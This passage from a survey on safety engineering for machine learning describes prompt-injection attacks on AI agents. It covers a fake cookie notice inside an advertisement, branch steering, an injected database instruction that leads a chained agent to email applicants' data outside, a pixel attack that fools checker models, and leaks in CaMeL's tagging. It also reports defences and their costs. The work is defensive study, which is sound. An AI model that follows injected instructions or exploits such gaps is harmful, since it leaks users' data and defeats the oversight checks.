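Foerster and colleagues tested the equivalent in software, on AI agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their attack put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so that an agent trying to dismiss the notice clicked through to the attacker's site. The defence compared the screenshot with a second source of evidence, the page's underlying code. This worked on static Google banners, where the code labels the frame as an advertisement. It failed on HTML5 banners, where the attacker had written both sources and could replace that label with one for a cookie notice.

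Other models also checked the first model's answer. An attack on the pixels of a banner got past this check too, even at settings that produced many false alarms. The altered pixels made the first model return a location and reasoning that matched the instruction, so the other models did not flag the answer.

Some attacks leave every sensor working correctly. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes AdvSim, a program that searches for ways other vehicles could drive that would make a self-driving system fail. Its scenarios increased collisions in simulation by 376%. After the developers retrained the system on both the original and the adversarial cases, it collided in 17.7% of cases. A second sensor would not help against such an attack, because it would detect the same dangerous manoeuvre.

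### A simple controller in reserve

A learned controller can run the system most of the time, while a simpler one that engineers can verify completely takes over when the system nears the limits of safe operation. This resembles Hansson's principle of automatic shutdown. The classic example is the dead man's handle, which stops a train if the driver falls asleep.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Braking takes $30^2/(2 \times 6) = 75$ metres, and a half-second delay adds 15, so the simple controller must take over at least 90 metres from the obstacle. This rule provably stops the car in time, whatever the learned controller was doing.

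The proof assumes that the measured distance is right. If an attacker makes the obstacle look 25% farther away, the controller takes over at a true distance of 72 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 15 metres per second. The designer can apply a safety factor of 1.25 to the takeover distance, or give the simple controller its own sensor, because fooling a shared camera would defeat both controllers.

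### Limits on where the system operates and what it may do

An *operational domain* is the set of conditions a system was designed for, such as motorways by day in good weather. Keeping the system inside its domain requires a detector that recognises when it leaves. The National Academies warn that if this detector relies on machine learning, it will make errors too. Satellite positioning and a clock can at least check the road and the time of day without depending on the camera.

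To set good limits, the designer has to know where the system fails. Dietterich reports a method that fits a model to earlier test results and uses it to choose the next simulated test. A runway detection system failed 57.2% of the tests chosen this way, compared with 0.6% of random tests. The designer can then exclude the conditions in which failures cluster, although an attacker who can create such conditions may still be able to make the system unavailable.

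For software agents, an independent barrier can be a limit on permitted actions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injections that adapt to the defence. An undefended agent based on GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's instruction in 52.4% of cases. Progent, which restricts the agent to tools suited to the user's request, reduced this to 7.7% and lowered task success by at most 7 points across the models tested. PIGuard, a filter that tries to recognise injected text, had stopped every attack in a standard fixed test but let 28.0% through when the attacks adapted.

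### Removing the hazard with CaMeL

Hansson's principles begin with *inherently safe design*, which means removing a hazard rather than guarding against it. For example, an engineer can use fireproof materials instead of keeping flammable ones cool. For an AI agent that reads email, the hazard is that text from strangers can influence its actions.

In 2023, Willison proposed a way to remove most of this hazard. A privileged language model reads the user's request and plans the actions but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but cannot act. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) turns this design into a working system called CaMeL.

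1. The privileged model writes a short program: fetch the latest email, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, send the reminder to that address.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the program already exists.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, they record where the value came from and who may read it.
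4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. Here the address came from an untrusted email, so the policy can block the message or ask the user to approve it.

The last two steps close a gap in Willison's original design. In that design, a malicious email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program, though itself unchanged, would send the message there.

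### What CaMeL costs

In Ma and colleagues' tests, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced ordinary task success more than any other defence on four of the five models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) report separate measurements of this loss. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that use a screen. When CaMeL's policy checks are off, the program is still fixed in advance, but nothing limits the values that go into it.

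| Tasks | Policy checks | Task success with CaMeL | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 professional tasks for teams of agents, five models | off | 21.6 points lower on average, 13.4 points lower for the two strongest models | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Simulated banking, two models | on | 37.5%, about half the rate with the checks off | Garby and colleagues |
| 109 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected | off | 57% within five attempts, 28% with one attempt | Foerster and colleagues |

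The 57% overstates what a user would get, because it counts a task as done if any of the five attempts succeeds, and someone would have to recognise which one succeeded. On the banking tasks, the policy checks blocked every attack but also ruled out many legitimate tasks that require acting on the contents of a file. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that with CaMeL, the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence.

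The loss seems to shrink as models improve, because a stronger planner can write a program that anticipates more situations. The security gain may also shrink, at least against known attacks. On Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They caution that adaptive attacks could succeed more often, as such attacks have against every frontier model in large tests.

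### Gaps that remain

An attacker who cannot add actions can still influence the choice between actions already in the program. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In the cookie notice example, the program contained a step for dismissing cookie notices, and the attacker supplied a fake one. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence that blocked every attack in the paper's own benchmark. With individual protections switched off, 174 of 199 attacks succeeded.

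Connecting several CaMeL agents can also bring back the vulnerability to planted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second summarised the result, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database could not change the first two agents' programs. But the summary became part of the request to the third agent, which treated it as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Their remedy passes outside data between agents through a separate channel that the planning model cannot read. This reduced average attack success from 0.2% to zero, but lowered task success on the professional tasks by about another 3 points.

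Garby and colleagues found leaks in the tagging itself. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on secret data changes it, but not when the step leaves it unchanged. A program can therefore use an unchanged variable to reveal whether a bank balance is above some amount. CaMeL also retries programs that its policy blocks, and each retry can reveal another yes-or-no answer. Twenty answers are enough to identify a whole number below a million.

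Their own agent runs on an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out such leaks. It did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data came from cannot reveal that a bill is false if the user has told the agent to trust the file.

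CaMeL also needs somebody to write and maintain the policies, a burden that Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. User approval becomes a weak final barrier if users see so many requests that they start to approve everything, which the researchers also acknowledge as a risk.

### Where adversarial inputs break safety engineering

The National Academies' report covers the wider task of fitting machine learning into established safety engineering. It argues for a new discipline that draws on both fields, and lists ten research gaps. An ordinary component has a written specification, but a learned component is in effect specified by its training examples. The report therefore suggests dividing the operational domain into scenarios, including attacks, and deciding how much data to collect and how accurate the component must be for each one. Scenarios that could cause severe harm need lower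 error rates. A separate team should collect its own test data, and each learned component should have a novelty detector and report how uncertain it is. After deployment, the operator should collect new kinds of input and retrain the system on them.

Adversarial inputs undermine several of these steps. Specifying a component by examples works only if inputs between the examples get answers between theirs, and adversarial examples violate this condition. Uncertainty estimates depend on the expected mix of inputs, but an attacker can send a different mix. The National Academies also judge that formal proofs cover too narrow a class of attacks and do not scale to large models, so engineers have to rely on testing. LipNeXt has since produced robustness certificates for networks with 2 billion weights, but only for small changes measured in $\ell_2$.

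According to the report, changes such as bad weather are more relevant than malicious perturbations for most applications, and verification should cover them as well. The report describes one promising approach, which is to train a generative model to produce these changes and then verify the network against everything that model can produce.
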